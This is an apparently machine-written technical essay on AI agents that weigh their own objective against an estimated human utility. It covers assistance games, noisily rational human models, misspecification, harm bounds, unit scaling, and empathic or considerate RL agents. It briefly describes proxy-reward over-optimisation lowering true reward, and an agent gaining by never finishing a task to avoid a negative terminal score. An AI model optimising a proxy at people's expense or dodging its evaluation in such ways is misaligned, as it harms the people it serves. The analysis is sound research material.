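# Agents that partly optimise a human's utility when their model of the human is wrong

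## Agents that give weight to a human's welfare, and the human models they rely on

Some artificial agents pursue only a person's welfare, while others also pursue an unrelated goal. Both kinds rely on a model of the person because they can't look up what the person wants. Every such model is wrong somewhere, so an agent meant to benefit someone can leave them worse off. Whether it does depends on how much weight it gives their welfare and how its model is wrong.

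Suppose a delivery company's household robot carries parcels from the front door of a flat to a storeroom, and the flat's resident works from home. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, such as one point for each parcel stored. *Utility* scores the overall outcome, commonly as a sum of rewards in which later ones count slightly less. A *policy* is a rule for what the robot does in each situation ("if a parcel arrives and the living-room door is open, go through the living room"). Designers rarely write the policy by hand. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the usual approach, in which people specify a goal and an optimisation algorithm finds the behaviour that scores best on it. This is convenient, but the algorithm does not protect anything the designers forgot to include in the goal.

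### The mixed objective

Two utilities matter in the flat. The robot's own goal, U_A, is prompt storage of parcels, and it takes no account of how the resident fares. The resident's true welfare is U_H. The robot cannot compute U_H, so its objective contains an estimate of it, Û_H, the human term. A weight w between 0 and 1 divides the objective between the two:

(1 − w)·U_A + w·Û_H

Suppose the robot has four options when a parcel arrives. The last three columns give the score of each option at three weights.

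| Option | U_A | Û_H | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel through the living room | 10 | −6 | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Carry it through the kitchen | 7 | −1 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Stay on the charging dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the parcel and wash the dishes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

At w = 0 the robot drives through the living room and interrupts the resident's work. At w = 0.5 it takes the slower kitchen route, which is slightly worse for the company but spares the resident most of the nuisance. At w = 1 the objective no longer includes the delivery, so the robot leaves the parcel by the door and does the dishes. When Û_H is wrong, the outcome between these points depends on both the weight and the size of the error.

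The human term scores how well things go for the resident, without giving the robot the resident's tastes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with morning coffee. A robot can learn from someone's behaviour that they want coffee and should then help them get some, but it doesn't need to want coffee itself.

### The assistance game

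The same paper gives the standard formal treatment of w = 1, now called an assistance game. The game has two players, a human and a robot. The initial state and a reward parameter θ are sampled from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the current state and act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. The world then moves to a new state. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

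Because the robot and the human share the same payoff, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it, so neither teaching nor learning has to be added to the objective as a separate aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ. This makes the game easier to solve, but it also means that an error in those probabilities directly affects what the robot does.

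θ can encode anything that fixes the person's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game inside a Minecraft-like world, where θ is the plan of a house and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Their assistant had to work out the plan from the player's moves. In one episode it built the walls too tall, the player broke a single surplus block, and the assistant removed the others.

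Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with the agents that economists study. An employee has their own desires, so an employer faces conflicting interests as well as missing information. An assistance game has no such conflict, so any misalignment comes from what the robot does not know. A mixed objective reintroduces the conflict, because the parcel robot at w = 0.5 also gives weight to the company's parcels and would sometimes inconvenience the resident even with a perfect model. Errors in the model are then a second source of misalignment.

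### Where the human model enters

The robot looks for the policy with the highest *expected* value of (1 − w)·U_A + w·Û_H. The human model's preference model, which covers what the resident wants, supplies Û_H. Its behaviour model, which covers how the resident acts given what they want and know, predicts how the resident will respond to each thing the robot might do, such as whether they will step aside in the corridor or shut the kitchen door after the second trip. The robot takes the expectation over these predicted responses.

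An error in the behaviour model can therefore worsen the results of even a robot with w = 0, since a resident who doesn't step aside as predicted delays the parcel. A robot with w = 1 needs to predict human behaviour just as much. Laidlaw and colleagues list the need for an accurate model of human responses among the main obstacles to scaling assistance games, because an assistant that misreads how people communicate may perform poorly with real people.

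The behaviour model can also be used to infer preferences from actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means finding the reward function that a person's recorded behaviour was serving. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the robot begins with a probability for each candidate θ, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that θ would have taken each observed action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The robot needs a behaviour model for the multiplication step, because a person's actions carry no information about what they want without a model connecting the two. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that every method of learning rewards from people contains such a connection, whether or not its designers give it much attention.

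### The noisily rational human

The usual choice of behaviour model is a person who tends to pick better options and sometimes slips. Such a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best option. Researchers also call this person Boltzmann-rational.

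Suppose the resident tells the robot which way to bring a parcel. The kitchen route is worth −1 to them and the living-room route −6. With β = 0.2, the exponentials are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30, so the resident asks for the kitchen 73% of the time and for the living room, by mistake, 27%. With β = 1, the mistake rate falls to 0.7%. When there are two options, the probabilities for a given β depend only on the difference in value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this two-option form for a person who decides whether to let a robot act or to switch it off, with switching off worth zero.

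Papers use opposite conventions for β. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) multiplies by β, as above. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by it, so there a higher β means a more erratic human.

Boltzmann rationality remains the default model in 2026. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of a language model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. It assumes that people rarely make serious mistakes and often make trivial ones, which is roughly how careful people behave, but it leaves out the other patterns in real mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite decades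 of findings on short-sightedness and over-optimism. They also give the example of a person who steers a robotic arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write that the true link between preferences and behaviour is far more complex than Boltzmann rationality or the other two common behaviour models, perfect optimality and causal entropy maximisation.

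### Noise, uncertainty and misspecification

An uncertain model, a wrong model and noisy data are different problems, though people often confuse them. More data helps with them to very different degrees.

The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the resident. Under "minds the living room", the kitchen route is worth −1 and the living-room route −6. Under "minds the kitchen", these values are swapped. With β = 0.2, each request for the kitchen route multiplies the odds of "minds the living room" by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.7, and each request for the living-room route divides them by the same factor.

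**Noise** is random error in the requests. A resident who minds the living room will still ask for it about a quarter of the time, however long the robot watches. The robot's model accounts for this error rate, so the errors slow the inference without biasing it. After three requests for the kitchen and one for the living room, the odds are about 7 to 1 that the resident minds the living room.

**Uncertainty** here means that the robot starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, one of which is true. Data removes this uncertainty. After twenty requests at the expected rate, the odds are roughly ten thousand to one in favour of the true hypothesis.

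**Misspecification** means that the truth is not among the possibilities the model allows. Suppose that a baby naps in the room beside the kitchen on 30% of days. On those days the kitchen route is worth −8 to the resident, and the living-room route is still worth −6. The resident always asks for the better route, which is the kitchen on ordinary days and the living room on nap days. The robot's model doesn't include naps, so it interprets each nap-day request as an error by someone who minds the living room. After seventy requests for the kitchen and thirty for the living room, the robot is almost certain of this false hypothesis, with odds of more than 10^17 to one. The hypothesis predicts kitchen requests 73% of the time, close to the true rate of 70%, so checking how often the resident asks for each route would not reveal the mistake.

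Hadfield-Menell describes a similar case involving a coffee-making robot. Its owner usually picks high-calorie drinks but sometimes chooses a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot cannot see the budget, treats the lighter choices as mistakes, and eventually makes only the high-calorie drinks.

Both cases are instances of a general result, which *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) states for a finite list of hypotheses. If each hypothesis has some initial probability and one is uniquely closest to the truth, the probability of that hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, even when the truth is not on the list. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly a hypothesis predicts the data that the truth generates. Enlarging the list removes the problem only if the larger list includes the truth. *Misspecification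 in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a corresponding result for models with infinitely many dimensions. If two hypotheses tie for closest, the robot may never settle on either. For example, if naps had fallen on half of all days, its odds would have drifted back and forth between the two wrong answers indefinitely.

The model that is closest in this sense may still lead to wrong conclusions about the resident's welfare, which is what matters here. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of misspecification on such conclusions "can range from non-existent to profound".

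An agent's model of how a person behaves can be wrong, as can its model of what the person prefers, and the two errors look much the same to the agent. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes people know everything relevant would conclude that the person wanted a walk. They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One model assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and benefits outsized weight, never gave that conclusion a high probability.

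### What counts as helping

"The robot helps the resident" is a comparison, and it needs something to compare with. Three yardsticks are in use or suggest themselves.

The natural comparison for an agent with a mixed objective is the selfish baseline, which is what the same agent would have done with no weight on the resident's utility (w = 0). If the resident does better than under that baseline, including the weight was worthwhile.

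Milli and colleagues compare the robot with a blindly obedient one. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the human can expect when the robot acts on its estimate of the human's preferences instead of following the literal order. If the robot's model is correct and it acts optimally, this advantage is never negative, because the robot can always obey when obeying is best. If the model lacks features that the human cares about, the advantage can be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with the obedient robot.

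For the remaining baseline, no assistance, Laidlaw and colleagues let their simulated human build alone. It completed 70.8% of the target house with about 200 block placements and removals. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the human needed only 158 placements and removals. With an assistant trained using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the figures were 71.6% and 203, so that assistant made little difference.

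All of these results, like the theorems about assistance games and the off-switch game, concern robots at w = 1. None of these works gives the robot a U_A, so they provide no test of the selfish baseline, and applying their findings to a mixture requires further argument. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, however, concerns the quality of the estimate Û_H, which is the same question at any weight, though how much a bad estimate changes behaviour still depends on w.

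The flat example shows how much the measures can differ. The robot with w = 0.5 is now certain that the resident minds it using the living room, so it uses the kitchen every day, even on days when the resident asks it not to. The table gives the resident's *true* welfare.

| Policy | Ordinary day (70%) | Nap day (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with w = 0.5: always the kitchen | −1 | −8 | −3.1 |
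| Selfish baseline: always the living room | −6 | −6 | −6.0 |
| Literal orders: whichever route the resident asks for | −1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Doing nothing: stay on the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot comfortably beats the selfish baseline. It loses to plain obedience because it overrides the resident on exactly the days when the resident has information the robot lacks, and it loses to an idle robot by more than three points. A delivery company deciding whether to add a human term to a robot that will be in the flat regardless would look at the selfish baseline and conclude that the term works. A resident deciding whether to let the robot in should compare it with the idle robot instead.

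## How the weight and the size of the error decide whether the human gains

Suppose the delivery robot has two ways to carry a parcel. The short route earns 10 points on the robot's own goal and is worth 0 to the resident. A detour earns 8, and the robot estimates that it is worth 6 to the resident. At weight w, the short route scores 10(1 − w) and the detour scores 8(1 − w) + 6w. The detour scores higher when 6w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25.

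More generally, a robot that has to give up c points of its own reward to provide an estimated benefit b will do so when

w > c ÷ (c + b), or equivalently w ÷ (1 − w) > c ÷ b

The ratio w/(1 − w) is the most own reward that the robot will give up for one point of estimated benefit to the human. This is a third of a point at w = 0.25, one point at w = 0.5 and nine points at w = 0.9. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar coefficient as a "budget" of negative reward that an agent will accept for the sake of others. The switch points that *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports for trained agents fit the formula.

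If the detour passes the room where the baby sleeps, its true value to the resident is −3, not the 6 that the robot estimated. Above w = 0.25, the robot takes the detour and gives up 2 points of its own reward, while the resident loses 3, so both are worse off than if the robot had been selfish. Below 0.25, the robot takes the short route and neither loses anything. If the estimate of 6 had been right, though, the resident would have missed out on those 6 points at the lower weight.

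A robot that also values its own objective ignores estimated benefits to the human that are too small to outweigh its own loss, whether or not those benefits are real. If helping would lose the robot 2 points, it acts only on estimates above 6 at w = 0.25 and above 2 at w = 0.5. It acts on any positive estimate at w = 1, or at any weight above 0 if it loses nothing by helping. For example, if two shelves suit the delivery company equally well, the robot will put the parcel on the one it thinks the resident prefers, however poor the evidence.

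### A limit on the harm

An elementary argument extends this to any number of options. Let π₀ be the policy of the selfish baseline, and let π_w be the policy that maximises the mixed objective. U_A(π), Û_H(π) and U_H(π) are the expected values of each utility under policy π. The own reward that the robot gives up is C = U_A(π₀) − U_A(π_w), which is never negative because no policy beats π₀ on U_A. Suppose that the estimate Û_H(π) is within ε of the true U_H(π) for every policy π. Then for any w above 0,

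U_H(π_w) − U_H(π₀) ≥ ((1 − w)/w)·C − 2ε

The proof takes three lines:

1. Since π_w maximises the mixed objective, (1 − w)·U_A(π_w) + w·Û_H(π_w) ≥ (1 − w)·U_A(π₀) + w·Û_H(π₀).
2. Rearranging and dividing by w gives Û_H(π_w) − Û_H(π₀) ≥ ((1 − w)/w)·C.
3. Replacing each of the two estimates with the true value changes the left side by at most 2ε, which gives the result.

Because C is never negative, giving weight to the resident can never leave them more than 2ε worse off than the selfish baseline. Once C reaches 2εw/(1 − w), the resident is not harmed, because a robot that sacrifices this much must have expected to benefit them by at least 2ε, and its error can account for at most 2ε of that benefit.

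In the two-route example, the estimate is 9 too high for the detour and correct for the short route. Subtracting 4.5 from both estimates would not change any choice, so we can treat the errors as +4.5 and −4.5 and set ε = 4.5. At w = 0.25, where the two routes tie, the bound for the detour is 3 × 2 − 9 = −3. The resident loses exactly 3, so no stronger bound can hold in general. At w = 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 7, but the resident still loses 3.

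With ε = 4.5, the sacrifice needed to rule out harm is 1 point at w = 0.1, 9 points at w = 0.5 and 81 points at w = 0.9. The robot can calculate its sacrifice, C, without knowing the resident's true welfare. A designer who trusts some value of ε can therefore check in advance whether a plan is certain to leave the resident no worse off. The check covers only the plan's net effect, so a favour in the morning that requires a large sacrifice can raise C enough to pass, even if the robot does a smaller harm in the afternoon that requires no sacrifice.

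At w = 1 the term in C disappears and only −2ε remains. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a stronger result for this case. If an agent's estimates are within ε of the truth for all policies and at every point in its history, it does at most 2ε worse than the best policy available. No mixture has this guarantee. Even with a perfect model, a robot at w = 0.1 will not give up 2 points to provide the resident with a benefit of 6.

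*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related guarantee for an assistant that maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. It too assumes a maximum error over all histories, and it allows separately for imperfect optimisation. It guarantees the human a net benefit only while the error stays below a limit.

### Raising the weight

It seems natural that more weight on the resident should mean more welfare for the resident. This is true of *estimated* welfare. Suppose that raising the weight makes the robot switch from plan P to plan Q, and write λ for the price w/(1 − w) before the change and λ′ for the higher price after it. Each plan was the best at its own price:

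U_A(P) + λ·Û_H(P) ≥ U_A(Q) + λ·Û_H(Q)

U_A(Q) + λ′·Û_H(Q) ≥ U_A(P) + λ′·Û_H(P)

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (λ′ − λ)·(Û_H(Q) − Û_H(P)) ≥ 0, so Q has at least as high an estimate as P. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) proves the corresponding property for weighted sums of two objectives in general. Ties cause little difficulty because, outside a countable set of weight ratios, all the best plans for two objectives have the same pair of scores (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026, *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*).

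The human's true welfare can fall as the weight w rises, because the proof covers only the robot's estimates of that welfare. In this example, the robot has four plans, and the detour no longer passes the baby's room.

| Plan | U_A | Û_H | True U_H | Weights at which the robot picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 0 | below 0.25 |
| Detour | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Detour, then tidy the hallway | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | none |
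| Leave the parcel until evening and tidy the resident's desk | 3 | 9 | −2 | above 0.625 |

As w rises, estimated welfare goes from 0 to 6 to 9. True welfare rises from 0 to 4, then falls to −2 because the resident can no longer find their papers. A designer who saw that a moderate weight helped and raised it further would make the resident worse off than with a selfish robot.

The hallway plan would be the best of the four for the resident, but no weight selects it, because at every weight either the detour or the desk plan has a higher total. It is still a reasonable compromise on the robot's own numbers, since no other plan beats it on both scores. Klemenc and Scagliotti note that weighted sums in general can miss some efficient compromises, whatever the weights.

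A similar rise and fall occurs at w = 1 when an algorithm optimises an imperfect objective harder. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that as training increases a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the true reward commonly rises and then falls. The paper also derives a point at which to stop training, given an assumed limit on how far the two rewards diverge. Stopping there may give up some true reward if the proxy is closer to it than assumed, and a designer who caps w out of caution takes the same risk.

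The algebra assumes that the robot finds the best policy at each weight, but real training may not find it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the second reduction did not consistently increase it. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the model tended to maximise it regardless of the weights. Changing the weights had more predictable effects once they gave the length reward only for correct answers. Neither reward represented a person's welfare, so the experiment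 tests the effect of weights but not of errors in a model of a human.

Imperfect optimisation also weakens the bound, especially at low weights. If the robot's policy falls short of the best mixed score by δ, the resident's guarantee falls by δ/w, because the second line of the proof divides by w. At w = 0.05, a shortfall of half a point lowers the guarantee by 10 points.

### Putting two utilities on one scale

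A weight of 0.2 is meaningful only if the two utilities share a unit. Suppose a programmer records the resident's welfare in tenths of a point, so that the detour's estimated benefit becomes 60. The threshold weight drops from 0.25 to 2/62, or about 0.03. A robot at w = 0.2 then switches from the short route to the detour, although only the unit has changed.

Multiplying the human term by k has the same effect as changing the weight from w to w′, where

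w′ ÷ (1 − w′) = k × w ÷ (1 − w)

With k = 10, a weight of 0.2 behaves like 0.71.

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, demonstrated this with an agent choosing among three actions. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it learned to take the best action for the second objective. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 and kept the same weights, the agent came to prefer the best action for the first. By the formula above, this raised the first objective's effective weight from 0.1 to 0.69. Their method instead limits how far each objective can shift the policy at each update, which makes the result independent of the units, but someone still has to decide how much influence each objective should have.

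The robot needs an exchange rate between delivery points and welfare points. Only the size of the unit matters, since adding 100 to the resident's welfare in every outcome leaves every choice unchanged. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) gives the standard term, "cardinal unit comparable", for utilities that share a unit but not a zero point.

The resident's choices do not reveal the unit of Û_H. In the noisily rational model, β multiplies the value of each option, so a resident with values twice as large and a β half as large would choose each option with the same probability. Choosing β therefore also sets the unit, and with it part of the weight. People's comparisons determine even less if they judge options by several criteria. With a single reward, the standard model of pairwise choice leaves only an additive constant undetermined. In *On Generalizing Preference-based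 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) find that this no longer holds when the reward has several dimensions.

Economists have long faced the same problem when they add up the welfare of different people. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) report a broad consensus that such comparisons require value judgements from outside the theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the same view of attempts to align AI with people's combined preferences. Caradonna and Raines propose defining a shared unit from preferences alone. Two utilities share a unit if some transfer, such as an extra unit of a good, raises both by the same amount from any starting point. Money would qualify for the company and the resident if an extra euro always added one point to each utility. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that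 these units measure how people feel. Often several units qualify, and adding up utilities in different units can rank the same outcomes differently, so someone has to choose which unit to use.

Another common approach is to rescale each utility to the same total or range. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, gives fairness as one reason, since an unscaled sum favours whoever has "the most magnified utilities". But rescaling can let a plan the robot would never carry out change which plan it chooses. In the table of four plans, the resident's estimated welfare runs from 0 to 9. If the robot thinks of a fifth plan that would be worth −90 to the resident, the range grows from 9 to 99, and rescaling shrinks the differences between the other four plans elevenfold. A weight of 0.5 then has the same effect as 0.08 did before, and the robot goes back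 to the short route.

An error that affects only the unit cannot make the resident worse off than the selfish baseline, because the robot behaves exactly as it would with a perfect model (ε = 0) and a different weight. The resident may get less help than the designer intended, or the company may lose more deliveries than it agreed to. The bound can look far worse than the actual outcome, because a mistake in the unit may produce a large ε. It is fairer to rescale the estimate to make ε as small as possible, and convert w to match, before applying the bound.

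### When a uniform limit on the error is plausible

The bound requires the estimate to be within ε for *every* policy, even though the proof uses the errors for only two, π_w and π₀. The robot chooses π_w partly because π_w has a high estimate, and a high estimate is more likely than others to be an overestimate, so the average error across policies can be very misleading about the error for π_w.

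Suppose the robot compares the short route with 1,000 other plans. Under any of these plans, the robot and the resident would each lose 1 point. The robot's estimates of the resident's utility contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A typical estimate is about −1, but the highest of the thousand will be around 2.2. A robot at w = 1 picks that plan and harms the resident. At w = 0.5, a plan needs an estimate above 1 to beat the short route, and about 23 plans will have one. At w = 0.2, a plan needs an estimate above 4, and the chance that any plan has one is about 0.03%. The robot's own stake protects the resident well against errors of this kind, though less well as the robot considers more plans.

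Long tasks make the requirement harder to meet, because small errors add up. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent at w = 1 whose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and whose estimate of it is off by at most ε. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They prove that it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) and that this limit is tight. For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of 2 points out of a possible 100, and an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20. Random errors are not necessarily much better, since they also show that in a simple environment with two actions, independent random errors of size ε can cause an expected loss a quarter as large as the worst case.

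A uniform limit on the error is most plausible for a robot with a short list of possible plans and little power to do damage. The delivery company could try out each route, ask the resident about it and forbid all routes not on the list. The estimate then has to be accurate only for the listed routes, including the one a selfish robot would take. We have no such assurance about an agent that invents its own plans, because it may have little evidence for its estimates of plans it hasn't tried. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, the error may have no finite limit ε.

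## Agents built with a mixed objective, and how they estimate the human's side

Several research groups have built agents that maximise a mixture of their own reward and someone else's. The designs differ mainly in where the estimate Û_H comes from. Some agents reuse their own values, some use a designer's guesses, and others infer a reward function from behaviour. Each source can lead to a different kind of error. Nearly all the experiments use small simulated worlds in which the "human" is another program.

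### Reusing the agent's own values

The golden rule was the loose inspiration for Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. Their robot learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. To value a situation for someone else, it constructs a state in which the two have swapped places and computes its own Q-value there. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns to predict this target:

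(1 − w)·[r + γ·max Q(s′)] + w·γ·max Q(s′ with the places swapped)

Here r is the robot's own reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Bussmann and colleagues use a selfishness parameter, β, so w = 1 − β.

In the first experiment, a robot earned 1 point for each step it stayed in working order, for up to 500 steps. It shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, and the cat left the room if it was harmed. Robots with a higher w harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

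The second experiment replaced the cat with a simulated human and added nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot with five batteries would gain 0.5 from a sixth, while a human with none would gain 1 from a first. The split was most equal at w = 0.5. At w = 0.75 the robot ended up with less than the human.

Projection worked here because the designers made the human value batteries exactly as the robot did. When values differ, the robot attributes its own wants to people who lack them and ignores whatever it has no stake in. If the delivery robot put itself in the resident's place, it would assume the resident wants to sit near the front door, where the parcels arrive, and places no value on quiet. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not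 benefit a cat. They suggest restricting projection to rewards that many agents share, such as avoiding physical harm, and letting the other agent signal when the robot is wrong.

The swapped Q-value also contains a behaviour model, because it assumes the other agent will go on to act as well as the robot would. The simulated human moved at random, so it would often have missed batteries the robot left for it. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure the effect of this error.

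*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the two agents have analogous values instead of identical ones, so that for every feature one agent values, the other values some corresponding feature to a similar degree. If one agent loves chocolate and the other loves liquorice, the first can understand the second by picturing the liquorice as chocolate.

A neural network called the imagination network carries out the translation. It takes the other agent's state and produces an altered state, which goes into a copy of the learner's own Q-function. Training pushes the network towards two aims. The learner's best action in the altered state should match what the other agent actually did, and the altered state should differ as little as possible from the original. A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the second aim. The agent then recovers the other's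 reward by running the usual definition of a Q-value backwards:

R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ·max Q̂(s′, a′)

EMOTE assumes that the other agent's utility has the same unit as the learner's, since every value it assigns to that agent comes from the learner's own Q-function. This makes the two rewards easy to add, but EMOTE cannot distinguish a person who cares ten times as much as the robot about everything from one who cares equally.

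Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in a game where a learner collected its own pellets and could also use up two other agents' pellets by stepping on the pellets. A selfish learner used up 2.38 and 1.66 of the others' pellets on average. With the image-based version of EMOTE, the learner used up 1.75 and 1.08, and it won 93% of games, compared with 95% for the selfish learner. The reported ranges overlap slightly.

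Analogy fails if the other agent has richer goals than the learner, because the translation can only use what the learner already values, or if their goals have little in common, as when one collects things and the other explores. A delivery robot living with a person would have both problems. In practice, high values of δ worked well. As δ approaches 1, the altered state approaches the original and the inferred rewards approach the learner's own, so EMOTE comes close to simply projecting the learner's rewards onto the other agent.

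### Supplying a set of possible values

Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a finite list of value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function measures how well things can be expected to go for someone from a given state onwards. The list may describe several people, or several guesses about one person. The agent receives α₁ times its own reward at each step, plus γ·α₂·F when it finishes, where F is the score of the state it leaves behind. They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Leaving γ aside, the ratio α₂/α₁ corresponds to w/(1 − w).

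They propose three versions of F:

- **Expected value:** the average of V(s′) over the list, weighted by probability.
- **Worst case:** the lowest V(s′) on the list among those with a probability above zero.
- **No negative change:** the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making things worse but earns nothing for making them better.

In an example that illustrates the difference, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the next player, who may come in through any of several entrances. The expected-value agent leaves the doll near most of the entrances. The worst-case agent minimises the doll's distance from the furthest entrance. The third agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would inconvenience one of the players.

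These versions respond differently to a wrong list. A single mistaken, very pessimistic entry can determine what the worst-case agent does, however improbable it is. The no-negative-change agent is partly protected against imaginary benefits. In the earlier example with four delivery plans, tidying the resident's desk had an estimated value of 9 and a true value of −2. If the resident starts at 0, this version gives all four plans a human term of 0, and the robot takes the short route at every weight below 1. The resident keeps their papers in order but loses the detour, which was worth 4 to them. This agent would still miss any harm that the list omits.

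Alamdari and colleagues measured the effect of the coefficients in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each had to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in a factory, and leave. The second agent followed a fixed policy. With α₁ = 1, the first agent learned one of three behaviours:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
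| below 1/90 | leaves without returning the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile when 90·α₂ exceeds 1. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so this is worthwhile when α₂ exceeds 1. The combined reward is −58 whichever agent goes first. Alamdari and colleagues calculated both thresholds by hand.

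The first agent had the second agent's exact rewards, so the experiment contains no modelling error, but the effect of one can be calculated from the table. If the first agent underestimated the other's need for the key tenfold, it would expect a gain of 9 instead of 90 and return the key only when α₂ exceeded 1/9. The threshold for w would rise from about 0.011 to 0.1. Between those weights, the second agent would lose 90 points so that the first could save 1. At w = 0.5 the error would make no difference, because the expected gain of 9 still easily outweighs the first agent's loss of 1.

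Now suppose the agent gets the sign wrong and estimates that returning the key would cost the other 90. It then keeps the key whatever the weight, and the second agent does no worse than with a selfish agent, which would also have kept it. But if the key's place were on the way out, so that returning it saved the first agent a point, a selfish agent would return it. The mistaken agent would return it only if α₂ were below 1/90. Above that, it would give up a point to deprive the other of 90. Whether a wrong sign does damage therefore depends on what a selfish agent would have done.

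An error about one person can also harm another. In a second example, an agent's shortest path crosses a garden, and the gardener loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. The agent cuts through the garden when the gardener's coefficient is 0 and walks round it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. If the gardener's true loss were only 2 points, an accurate agent with a coefficient of 10 would not build the fence, because 10 times 2 is less than 50. An agent that overestimated the loss tenfold would still build it, and the third agent would have to walk further to spare the gardener a small loss.

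The agent receives the human term only when it finishes, so an agent that expects a negative F may gain by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the agent does not discount future rewards, every step gives it a negative reward, and at least one policy is certain to finish.

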